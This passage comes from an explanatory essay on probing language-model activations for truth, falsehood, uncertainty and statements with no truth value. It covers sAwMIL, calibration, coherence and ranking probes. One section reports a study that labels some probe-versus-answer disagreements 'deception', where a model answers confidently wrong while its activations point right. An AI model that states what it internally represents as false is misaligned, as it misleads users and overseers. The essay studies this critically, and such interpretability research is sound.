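The three datasets contain 22,655 short statements, of which 6,252 are neither true nor false. The true and false statements come from a geographical database, a drug database and a dictionary. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used only simple relations between two things, such as a city and its country, so that each of these statements would be unambiguously true or false. About half of all the statements contain "not".

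To invent names, they used a program that splits real ones into overlapping pieces of two or three letters, counts how often each piece follows another, and strings pieces together at the same rates. It produced 500 city names. Removing those found in the geographical database left 310, and removing those that web searches showed were spelled nearly the same as real cities left 219. The invented names look ordinary, as in "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia" and "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging".

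Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate" neither true nor false, and they label the version without "not" the same way. Their reason is that no model can have learned anything about a name made up for the experiment. One could instead call the version with "not" true, since a city that doesn't exist isn't located anywhere.

This makes the third class a test of knowledge, but it also gives a probe an easy cue. Every neither statement contains two names that the model has almost certainly never seen, and no true or false statement contains an invented name. For the drug dataset, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also removed real names that were too rare to appear in common collections of text. A probe for "has no truth value" and a probe for "mentions unfamiliar names" would therefore receive the same training labels, just as the true bit and the prescribed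 answer coincided on the ally trials in Jayabahu's game. In their limitations section, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for further work to check whether these statements capture how models represent "unknown, ambiguous, or context-dependent facts".

### How the three-way probe works

The new probe is called sAwMIL, for Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning. It treats the activations for all the tokens in a statement as one bag. The label applies to the whole bag, and the probe is trained to identify which tokens carry the signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train is-true, is-false and is-neither probes, each of which separates one class from the other two. For the is-true probe, bags from true statements are positive and all others are negative.

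Training starts with a support vector machine. No token in a negative bag should carry the signal, so each should score −1 or less. At least one token in a positive bag should carry it, but the labels don't identify which one, so the requirement applies to the bag's average. That average should be at least what it would be if one token scored 1 and the rest scored −1, which is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8 for a bag of ten tokens and −0.5 for a bag of four. The method allows violations but penalizes them.

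The next stage uses this classifier to score every token from the positive bags. A token becomes a positive example if it scores within a top fraction that the researcher has set in advance and belongs to the part of the statement that settles its truth, which is "Latvia" in the example about Riga. All other tokens become negative examples.

In the last stage, the method discards the bags and trains an ordinary support vector machine on single tokens with their new labels, so each of the three finished probes is still a vector w and a number b. To combine the probes, the method rescales their scores, raises e to the power of each, and divides each result by their total. Rescaled scores of 2 for true, 0 for false and −1 for neither become 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

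### Sets with one label, two labels or none

The three probabilities always add up to 1, even if a statement resembles nothing in the training data. To decide when the probe should abstain, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use conformal prediction, a method that replaces a single answer with a set of labels. They hold back about a fifth of each dataset for it. For every label, the method computes how badly that label fits the probe's output:

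misfit = (1 − (p − q)) / 2

Here p is the probability of the label in question and q is the highest probability among the other labels. If the probabilities are 0.84 for "true", 0.11 for "false" and 0.04 for "neither", the misfits are about 0.14, 0.87 and 0.90. The method then compares each label's misfit with the misfits of the held-back statements' correct labels, and keeps the label if more than 10 percent of those are at least as large.

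The probe gives a confident reading when the set contains one label. It abstains when the set contains two labels, because it can exclude neither, and when the set is empty, because every label fits unusually badly. The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least 90 percent of the time on average, if new statements come from the same mixture as the held-back ones. The guarantee does not cover borderline statements, because the mixture contained none.

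An evenly divided statement can get the empty set from an accurate probe and the set {true, false} from a less accurate one, so the empty set can't be read as "without a truth value", nor {true, false} as "partly true". For example, if a statement has probabilities of 0.48 for true, 0.48 for false and 0.04 for neither, the misfit of both "true" and "false" is 0.5. A held-back statement has a misfit above 0.5 only if the probe preferred a wrong label. If the probe classifies more than 90 percent of the held-back statements correctly, fewer than 10 percent have misfits that large, so both labels drop out and the set is empty. If the probe is right less than 90 percent of the time, both labels stay in. This assumes that the misfits from all three classes are pooled.

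### Where two-way probes put invented cities

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared six methods on 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, released in 2024 and with between 3 and 15 billion parameters. Seven were base models and nine had further training for chat. Three of the methods were two-way probes, among them Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probe, which read the last token and learned only from true and false statements. To let these probes also classify statements as "neither", the researchers added conformal prediction, which gives each statement a set of possible labels, and counted a statement as "neither" if its set did not contain exactly one label. With an accurate two-way probe, this method classifies statements with scores in the middle of the range as "neither".

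In Llama-3-8B, the mean-difference probe separated true and false statements about cities well, but it gave most statements about invented cities scores deep in the true or false range. All three two-way probes often made this mistake. A confident score from such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the statement as either true or false. A user who checks only the statements with scores near 0.5 would miss most of those about things absent from the model's training data.

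Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's result is not enough to support their inference that the two-way probes rely on spurious features instead of truth. A probe could track truth in statements that are true or false and still give a statement about Staakess an extreme score, because its training did not determine that score. The comparison was also uneven, because only the three-way probes had invented names in their training data.

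Comparing sAwMIL with an ordinary three-way support vector machine helps separate the effect of the third class from the effect of using every token. The support vector machine was trained on all three classes but used only the last token, and on that token it performed about as well as sAwMIL. Most of the improvement over two-way probes therefore seems to come from training on examples of the third class. Using every token helps when the end of the claim in a text is unknown. With whole statements as input, sAwMIL outperformed the support vector machine in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset.

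Asking the models directly was no substitute for probing them, because they tended to overuse one label ("false" for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct) and small changes in the instructions sometimes changed the results a great deal.

To check whether sAwMIL generalized, the researchers tested it on subjects it had not been trained on. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The averages over the 16 models, with no abstentions, were as follows.

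| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on drugs | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Drugs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

When the probe is allowed to abstain, its average score on new subjects rises from 0.63 to 0.82 after training on cities, from 0.76 to 0.88 after training on drugs, and from 0.81 to 0.86 after training on words. The higher averages exclude every statement on which the probe abstained. In ordinary text, the excluded statements might include many of the hedged and borderline sentences.

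The transfer shows that the third class isn't specific to geography or medicine, but not that it concerns truth. In all three datasets, unfamiliar names distinguish the statements that are neither true nor false from the rest, so a probe that had learned to detect such names would transfer too.

### Are truth and falsehood opposites?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the is-true and is-false directions do not point exactly opposite ways, as they would if truth and falsehood were two ends of one line. Their paper reports an "effective rank", which measures how many independent directions a set of vectors contains. For two vectors, it is 1 if they lie on a single line and 2 if they are at right angles and equally long. The average was 1.73 for the simpler three-way probe and 1.93 for sAwMIL. If Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad calculated it in the usual way, from the entropy of the singular values,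 and the directions are equally long, these averages correspond to angles of about 145 and 120 degrees, rather than 180.

The researchers conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. But an angle of 120 degrees can arise even if the two are exact opposites, because each probe also has to exclude the neither statements. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and neither statements at (0, 1.73), so that the three groups are equally far apart. The average of the false and neither groups is (−0.5, 0.87), and the is-true direction, which runs from that average to the true group, is (1.5, −0.87). By the same calculation, the is-false direction is (−1.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart. Without the neither group, they would be (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which are exact opposites.

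Real activations are less neatly arranged than those in the example, where a two-way probe would score every statement that is neither true nor false at 0. The real probe scored most such statements much further from 0. Still, the angle depends both on where the third group lies and on how truth and falsehood relate to each other. An experimenter could separate these two influences by replacing the invented names with a different third group and checking whether the angle changes.

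### Steering the model along a direction

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether these directions also affect what a model writes. They cut each statement off before the word that determines whether it is true, leaving, for instance, "The city of Riga is in". They then shifted the activation at the last remaining token along a probe's direction, and separately in the opposite direction, and measured how each shift changed the log-probability of the correct ending, here "Latvia". They made the same measurements for a random ending of equal length.

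Suppose the forward move raises the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", by 0.6 and that of the random ending by 0.2, while the backward move lowers them by 0.4 and 0.1. The difference between the two moves is then 1.0 for the correct ending and 0.3 for the random one. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.7, the effect specific to the correct ending. Dividing this by the variation that the analysis leaves unexplained makes results comparable across models. The table gives the pooled effects for the larger of two step sizes.

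| Direction | Effect | 95% interval | Statistically significant in |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, is-true | 0.439 | 0.357 to 0.520 | 41 of 48 cases |
| TTPD | 0.411 | 0.332 to 0.491 | 40 of 48 cases |
| Three-way support vector machine, is-true | 0.334 | 0.267 to 0.402 | 34 of 48 cases |
| Mean difference | 0.155 | 0.116 to 0.193 | 24 of 48 cases |

TTPD, a two-way method by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, fits a truth direction together with a second direction for whether a sentence is negated. Its effect is close to sAwMIL's, and their intervals overlap almost entirely, so finding a direction that influences the output does not require a third class. The measure also ignores the sign of the effect, so a direction that made correct endings less likely, compared with random ones, would count as much as one that made them more likely.

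For the three-way probes, the test covered only the is-true direction, so it doesn't show whether a model uses the is-neither direction at all, for example to decide when to admit that it doesn't know something. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, the evidence for a third signal is weaker than the evidence for a truth signal.

### Familiar fictions and unfamiliar inventions

Fiction can help separate lack of truth value from unfamiliarity, because many models have learned about places that do not exist. Later experiments reused the three datasets with 21 models of up to 73 billion parameters. The experimenters added statements about cities from films, books and games, about fictional drugs and diseases, and about words from Roald Dahl's books and the invented languages Dothraki and Na'vi. They labelled all of these "neither", although whether a claim can be true within a story is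 a separate question. They measured how familiar the names were by the probability a model gave them in context. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.24 for true statements about cities, 0.17 for fictional ones and 0.02 for those with computer-generated names.

The experimenters first trained sAwMIL probes to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group of statements that are neither true nor false as true, retrained the probes, and counted how many of the actually true statements changed classification. As a control, they added to the true class random activations with the same averages and spread as the model's own. The following percentages combine changes in both directions across all 21 models.

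| Added to the true class | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated names | 4.3 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Fictional names | 4.3 | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| Random activations | 2.6 | 4.3 | 7.8 |

For drugs and words, the unfamiliar, computer-generated names disturbed the probes more than the fictional ones did, even though both groups had the same label. The third class is therefore not uniform. Familiarity is a plausible reason, though fictional statements also differ from the computer-generated ones in other ways. For cities there was no difference. Random activations alone caused 50 to 60 percent as many changes as the computer-generated names, so much of the disturbance may come simply from adding unrelated points to the true class.

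The changes were also mostly in one direction. After the computer-generated names were added to the true class, the probes accepted many true statements that they had previously missed, as one would expect if the boundary moved outwards. They rejected only 0.8 percent of the true statements about cities that they had accepted before, 3.0 percent of those about drugs and 5.1 percent of those about words. With random activations the figures were 1.9, 3.1 and 4.8 percent, so by this measure the unfamiliar names did no more damage than noise.

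The mean-difference probe was far more fragile than sAwMIL. Adding random activations to the true class changed 74 percent of its verdicts on words, compared with 7.8 percent for sAwMIL. Both probes used the same models and activations, so the difference comes from the probe. Extra points can shift a class average a long way, and the mean-difference direction shifts with it. An unstable verdict therefore does not by itself show that the model is unsure.

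The models' own answers changed more than the sAwMIL readings. When the prompt presented as true a list of statements with computer-generated names, the median model stopped accepting 51 percent of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before, and 49 percent of those about words. With fictional names, the figures were 27 percent for cities and 34 percent for words.

Some of the withdrawn statements are closer to borderline truth than anything in the neither class. They include "A violin is a string", which is labeled true in the dictionary data, and a statement that canola is an oil. The experimenters found groups of such loosely fitting categories in 12 of the 21 models. Other groups involved rare words and ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio. These findings are only suggestive, because the experimenters had a language model describe each group and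 told it to look for properties such as ambiguity and rarity. They also don't report how often borderline statements changed compared with clear ones. Counting changes is a coarse method, since a statement either flips or doesn't, and *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a graded alternative.

### Impossible statements

"This triangle has four sides" uses only familiar words, but unlike an ordinary falsehood such as "Paris is in Spain", it could not have been true. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) tests for this difference in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The study used 85 prompts from 17 philosophical families and a second set covering 15 topics. Each of these topics appears as a truth, an ordinary falsehood, an improbable claim, a sentence whose words do not make sense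 together, and a necessary falsehood. Because every class covers the same topics, a probe can't separate the classes by topic.

In its answers, the model called 12 of the 15 ordinary falsehoods contradictions. But a probe trained on its activations to detect impossibility separated the two kinds of falsehood with an AUROC of 1.00 on topics that it had not seen in training. At the best layer, the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 0.97. With 15 statements in each class, that would be one mistake in 30.

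A truth probe in the same model separated impossible statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for separating impossible statements from ordinary falsehoods was 0.20. This means that the probe ranked 80 percent of the pairs in the second comparison in the reverse order, though the abstract describes the result as a failure to separate the two groups. If the scoring ran the same way in both comparisons, the probe usually scored impossible statements as less false than ordinary falsehoods. Read as degrees of truth, such scores would usually place a statement like "a triangle has four sides" closer to the truth than one like "Paris is in Spain".

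The direction for impossibility was almost at right angles to the truth direction and partly overlapped with the direction for nonsense sentences. In this model, the activations for necessary falsehoods therefore resemble those for nonsense more than those for ordinary falsehoods. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a related comparison of commonplace, improbable and impossible events in several models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. It reports that the models understand the real world on a basic level. The Gemma 3 study used one small model and 15 topics, and did not test whether the model uses the direction for impossibility.

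Matched topics also suggest how to build a third class for borderline statements. The set could include "A man of 1.78 m is tall" alongside "A man of 1.50 m is tall" and "A man of 2 m is tall". These sentences differ only in a number, and all three heights are common in training text. A probe that separated the borderline sentences from the others across many adjectives and scales could not be relying on unfamiliar names. It might still have learned to detect middling numbers, so the set would also need clear cases with middling numbers, such as "A man of 1.78 m is taller than 1.60 m".

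## What a score between true and false means

Most truth probes have no third class and return one number between 0 and 1. A score close to 0.5 has at least three possible explanations. The model may be unsure, as it should be about whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. The statement may be a borderline case, like "A man of 1.78 m is tall", even though the model has every relevant fact. Or the probe may be unable to separate true from false statements at that layer, in which case "Paris is in France" would also score about 0.5.

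### Telling the explanations apart

A researcher can check for a weak probe by running it on clearly true and clearly false statements with similar subjects and wording. If these score near 1 and 0, the probe at least works on that kind of sentence. It is harder to tell an unsure model from a borderline statement, but one way is to add information to the prompt. A delivery record should move the score for "The parcel arrived on Monday" towards 0 or 1. If a man is borderline tall, a more exact measurement of his height should hardly move the score for "The man is tall", because the statement is borderline even when his height is known.

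In *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) built a probe that detects some of these differences, though they tested it on images rather than text. They start from a survey in which about 60 percent of people said that an olive is a fruit. Somebody who has seen one olive in a martini glass, and heard it called a "blicket", might also be 60 percent sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket. The survey result reflects the fuzzy edges of the word "fruit", whereas the person is unsure because they have seen too few blickets.

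An ordinary probe fits a single direction w. A Gaussian process probe instead computes a distribution over all the linear probes that the labelled examples allow, and measures how closely their scores for a new activation agree. If the new activation lies close to training examples with conflicting labels, nearly all the probes give it a score of about 0.5. If it lies far from every training example, half of the probes might give it 0.01 and the other half 0.99. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the scores are spread much more widely in the second.

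Wang and colleagues calculate two quantities from this distribution. "Episteme" is high when the probes agree. "Alea" is the average uncertainty about the label that would remain if we knew which probe was right. Alea is 0.69, its maximum, when all the probes give 0.5, and only 0.06 when half give 0.01 and half give 0.99. For the olive as a fruit, the method returned a probability of 57 percent, close to the survey, with an episteme of 2.3 and an alea of 0.63. For the olive on the tree as a blicket, episteme was only 0.49, but the probability was 91 percent. So a probe with little evidence doesn't always return a score near the middle.

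Wang and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of coloured shapes, then corrupted the labels given to the probes. Pictures that had a property kept their positive label 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the time. At 50 percent the right score is 0.5, and with enough examples the Gaussian process probe's scores centred there. An ensemble of 100 logistic-regression probes, each trained on a random resample of the examples, gave scores near 0 or 1 once it had eight or more examples. This is probably because activations have so many dimensions that a linear probe can fit a handful of random labels perfectly.

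The method separates a shortage of examples from conflicting labels, but conflicting labels have several causes. If a model has not learned which countries some small towns are in, its activations for true and false statements about them will be similar, and the labels in that region will be mixed. The same happens at a layer where the model has not yet computed whether a statement is true. Labels also conflict if several people label borderline statements and disagree. All three would raise alea, so it would not distinguish facts the model has not learned from vague words.

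### Why the logistic function does not produce a probability

A probe's raw score is the activation's distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector w. The boundary and the direction of w depend on the training data, but its length often depends on a setting that has nothing to do with truth.

Suppose all true training statements lie at 1 along the truth direction and all false ones at −1, and call the length of w the scale, c. For each statement, logistic regression adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−c)), which is 0.31 at a scale of 1, 0.05 at a scale of 3 and 0.00005 at a scale of 10. This penalty keeps falling as c grows, so perfectly separable data have no best scale. Researchers therefore usually add regularisation, a second penalty on large weights. If this second penalty is (λ/2)c², the best scale satisfies 1/(1 + e^c) = λc. The table gives the best scale for three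 values of λ, with the readings for a true training statement and for a new statement at 0.4.

| λ | Scale c | True training statement | New statement at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.016 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.0000045 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.98 |

The three probes use the same direction, classify every statement the same way and have the same AUROC. Whether the new statement looks doubtful or almost certain depends on λ, which is often left at the software package's default. The number of training steps has a similar effect, because w keeps growing on separable data as long as training continues.

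The logistic function gives a real probability when true and false statements are equally common and have the same bell-shaped spread around their averages, and w has the length that fits this spread. If the average is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the standard deviation is s, the correct raw score at position x is 2x/s². A statement at 0.2, slightly on the true side of the middle, then has a probability of 0.60 if s is 1 and 0.98 if s is 0.32.

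That 0.98 means that 98 percent of the clear cases at this point are true. The figure does not apply to a borderline statement at the same point, because that statement is not one of the clear cases. The more tightly a model groups the clear true and false cases, the more extreme the score for a statement slightly closer to one group than the other. A better layer or model could therefore make borderline statements look more certain, even if their position stays the same.

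### Calibration

A probe is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the statements it scores at 0.7 are true. The usual way to calibrate a probe is to hold back some labelled statements and fit a second, very small logistic regression to them that converts raw scores to probabilities. This corrects a badly chosen scale as long as the probe makes some mistakes on the held-back statements. If it makes none, the second regression has no best scale either.

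Researchers judge probabilities with proper scoring rules. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, define these as penalties that a forecaster minimises, on average, only by reporting the probability he or she believes. The squared penalty is proper. If a forecaster is 70 percent sure of rain, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1. The absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) is not a proper penalty. It rewards exaggeration, because the same forecaster would average 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by reporting 1.

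The penalty in logistic regression is also a proper scoring rule, so a probe minimizes its expected penalty by giving each training statement the probability that it is labeled true, given its activations. But when the activations reveal an undisputed label, that probability is close to 0 or 1. Scoring rules also need an outcome, such as whether it rained, and no outcome settles whether a man of 1.78 m is tall. A probe that is well calibrated on clear cases could therefore give any score to the statement that he is tall.

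Adding unclear statements to the test set might not expose the problem, because calibration is averaged over all statements with the same score. Suppose a probe gives 100 statements a score of 0.7, and 80 of them are plain while 20 are approximate, like "France is a hexagon". If 68 of the plain statements and 2 of the approximate ones are labeled true, that makes 70 out of 100, and the probe looks perfectly calibrated. But the plain statements should have scored 0.85 and the approximate ones 0.10.

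Calibration does not make individual scores consistent with each other either. A system can give 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation and still be calibrated, as long as 70 percent of all the claims it scores at 0.7 are true, and 60 percent of those it scores at 0.6. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, looked for such conflicts in the outputs of Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to return calibrated probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items from two collections, one on whether a sentence follows from another and one on medical research questions. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to 1, and the sums were off by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model whose probabilities they took from its first output token, the average gap was 0.293, and in 196 of 480 pairs it rejected both a claim and its negation.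 Jev's conflicts were concentrated where it was uncertain, which is the range that matters for graded claims. These results are for model outputs, not probe scores, but a calibrated probe could have the same fault.

### Calibration and the advantage of probes over answers

Early studies found that probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers concluded that the models were in effect lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) proposed a less dramatic explanation in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They compared logistic-regression probes with direct questions for GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both small even then, on BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims written by crowdworkers). The table gives the percentage correct for GPT-J.

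| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

The probes were well calibrated on all three tests. The model's answers were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between probes and answers. They call it "confabulation" when the answer is confidently wrong but the probe is unsure, and "deception" when the answer is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, though they don't claim that these models intended anything. They call it "heterogeneity" when answers and probes each do better on different questions. Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and it also had many cases where the probe was wrong.

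Much of the probes' advantage therefore came from appropriately uncertain scores on hard questions, not from more correct answers. A probe score of 0.5 on a false claim that the model makes confidently is poor evidence that the model represents the claim as false. The comparison also favoured the probes because they had been trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the models had been given none. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on question-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. They also thought better prompts would probably change the results, especially on CREAK, where the models' answers were hardly better than guessing.

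### Whether activations contain more than the output

Newer studies differ on how much a model's activations add beyond its output. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a mean-difference probe for right and wrong answers from only fifty labelled questions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, choosing the answer furthest along the probe's direction beat choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability. The gain was up to 32 percentage points on two sets of exam questions, and 38.1 to 51.8 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

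The baseline may be weak, because the probability of a written answer can also depend on its length and how common its wording is. In judging single answers as right or wrong, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's probability. The directions were also narrow in scope. One learned from science exam questions worked on related school subjects but not on TruthfulQA.

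Other studies found smaller gains, and their results suggest that a probe's score may mostly duplicate the confidence already visible in the output. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3 percent of the raw probe signal across 14 models. The remainder varied with the model's architecture and training. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined activations with output-based predictors. On multiple-choice questions, the activations raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. They added 0.004 or less on a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, where the output-based predictor was already nearly perfect.

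A score may also reflect how hard the question is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe on small models with simple features of the prompt, including the question's category. The probe predicted whether an answer would be correct only 2.4 percentage points better than those features did, a difference within the noise. The paper attributes this to correctness being "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and found that another model's activations generally worked as well as the model's own. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. Such a probe may score a question at 0.5 because models in general get it right half the time, whatever this particular model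 would answer.

A high score also doesn't rule out an error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares falsehoods that a model bases on strong but misleading associations with falsehoods that have no such basis. Activations for the first kind largely overlapped with those for correct answers, while activations for the second kind formed separate clusters. The paper concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether it is right.

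For questions with definite answers, a middling score seems closer to a degree of belief than to a degree of truth, and the belief is not always the model's own. All these studies labelled answers as either correct or incorrect. A model could still represent how tall a man is, or how close a claim is to being true, in a way that such labels don't reveal.

### Comparing several probes

Hess and Levine propose a way to check whether a model has a belief before asking how strong it is. They would train several probes, for example on different layers, and apply each to several wordings of a claim and its negation. They would then find the set of probabilities that obeys the laws of probability and is closest to all the probes' readings, and take the remaining distance as the measure of incoherence.

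Suppose three probes each give "The coin will land heads" a score of 0.5. Let the distance between a probability p and a score q be 2(p − q)², and let the incoherence be the smallest total distance from a single p to all three scores. Here the closest p is 0.5 and the incoherence is 0. If the probes give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the closest p is still 0.5, but the incoherence is 2 × (0.16 + 0 + 0.16) = 0.64. Hess and Levine would count the first case as a coherent, uncertain belief. In the second, the model may have no belief about the coin, or the probes may have missed the right features. Averaging the scores would hide this difference, because the average is 0.5 in both cases.

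For one probe, one claim and its negation, the squared distance reduces to (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², the first term of the contrast-consistent search loss. The second term, which penalises outputs of 0.5, has no obvious counterpart when there are many probes. Hess and Levine discuss several replacements, including one based on entropy, and all of them favour outputs near 0 or 1.

Even without such a term, some measures of incoherence favour probabilities near 0 or 1. Hess and Levine show this for a distance based on the logarithmic scoring rule. If random noise with variance S² affects the raw scores for a claim with probability p and for its negation, the expected incoherence is about S²p(1 − p)/2, which is 0.125 S² at p = 0.5 and 0.045 S² at p = 0.9. This happens because the logistic function is steepest in the middle, so the same noise moves a probability of 0.5 much further than one of 0.9. A method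 that minimises incoherence would therefore tend to push an accurate 0.5 towards 0 or 1.

The method tests readings against the laws of probability, so it is a test for degrees of belief. The degree theorist assigns 0.66 to "He is tall or he is not tall" and 0.34 to the contradiction, where probability requires 1 and 0. These two errors of 0.34 would add 2 × (0.34² + 0.34²) = 0.46 to the incoherence, so a probe that measured degrees of truth perfectly would appear to have found no belief. If the only claims are "He is tall" and its negation, probes that agree on 0.34 and 0.66 pass whether the model's information about his height is uncertain or exact.

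### Soft labels

Because the labels are all 0 or 1, calibration doesn't determine what a score in the middle of the scale means. A researcher could instead ask 100 people whether a man of 1.78 m is tall and use the share who say yes as the label. If 34 do, the penalty becomes −0.34 log p − 0.66 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.34. Training then favors a middling score, and w can no longer grow without limit, since scaling it up would push this score too far from 0.34. Marks and Tegmark discarded the CommonClaim claims on which annotators disagreed, which would be a natural source of such labels.

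A probe trained this way would estimate how likely a randomly chosen person is to agree with a statement. Whether that likelihood is a degree of truth depends on one's theory. It fits Égré's account, in which people draw the line for "tall" at different heights. But the same label of 0.34 could come from a factual question that 34 percent of people get right, such as one about an obscure capital city. Unless soft labels came with a record of why people disagreed, the probe would learn to treat widespread ignorance and vagueness alike.

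### Ranking probes

It is often easier to judge which of two claims is truer than to score either one. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) adapted contrast-consistent search to rankings in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*. They gave a model sentences ending in a blank, such as "The size of Canada is ___", and trained a linear probe, without labels, to score each item from the activations at the blank.

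The original loss forces each pair of items towards 0 and 1, which makes little sense when four countries have four different sizes. One of the replacements requires only that two scores differ by at least some margin m:

loss = min(max(0, A − B + m), max(0, B − A + m))

With a margin of 0.2, scores of 0.6 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.1, and scores of 0.7 and 0.5 have a loss of 0. An item can therefore stay in the middle without penalty. Another version compares three items at a time. A third, ordinal regression, keeps a single direction w but uses several offsets b as thresholds. With four items, it codes the third rank as 1, 1, 1, 0 because the item passes the first three thresholds but not the last. With labelled data, the same design could handle grades such as "false", "partly true" and "true", and researchers would need to supply only the order of the grades, not the distances between them.

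Stoehr and colleagues tested the probes on 69 lists of facts, such as countries by size, on product reviews, and on 38 sets of adjectives that differ in intensity, such as "small", "smaller", "tiny" and "microscopic". They probed DeBERTa (100 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), and compared the probes with prompting the same models and the much larger MPT-7B. The probes ranked items better than prompting the same models did, and about as well as prompting MPT-7B. The version that compares three items did best on average. Probes trained on some rankings also worked on others, particularly among the adjectives, so these models represent intensity in a similar way across scales.

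The probes don't identify which end of a ranking is the top. The scoring treats "tiny, small, large" and "large, small, tiny" as the same answer, so pairwise accuracy cannot fall below 50 percent. Stoehr and colleagues also left out rankings with ties, although ties are common among claims that are simply true.

A man of 2.10 m is taller than one of 2 m, but "He is tall" is completely true of both, so ranking things by size differs from ranking statements by truth. The degree of truth rises through the borderline range and then levels off, while the ranking continues. A ranking probe recovers something closer to the quantity behind the vague word, in this case height. Converting height into a degree of truth also requires fixing the heights at which "tall" starts and stops being a matter of degree. An epistemicist could use the same ranking for degrees of belief, since a taller man is more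 likely to be above the unknown cutoff for "tall".

### Graded belief stability

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, by Samantha Dies, Branden Fitelson and Tina Eliassi-Rad, introduces a different kind of degree, which is how well a model's belief survives when considered alongside other statements the model does not reject. "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" might get the same score, but if the model also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile.

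The measurement starts with the three-way probe sAwMIL, calibrated on held-out statements. A statement counts as a belief if its most probable label is "true", and as a non-disbelief if that label is "true" or "neither". The threshold for belief is the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs. For each belief P and each non-disbelief x, the researchers write "Given x, P" and apply another three-way probe, which they trained on such conditional sentences. The graded stability of P is the share of non-disbeliefs x for which the probability of "true" for "Given x, P" stays above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.45 and the four conditional sentences for P have probabilities of "true" of 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.20, the stability of P is 0.75.

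Dies and her colleagues applied this to 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about cities, drugs and words. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. The ordinary probability of a statement explained less than half of the variation in its stability, and the same statements tended to be unusually fragile across models.

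They also checked whether the scores for P, x and "Given x, P" could all come from one consistent set of probabilities. At most 0.21 percent of pairs in any setting met this condition exactly. But the adjustments needed to make the scores consistent were small, typically 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for words. Small adjustments can still matter, because stability is a count of how often a score crosses a threshold.

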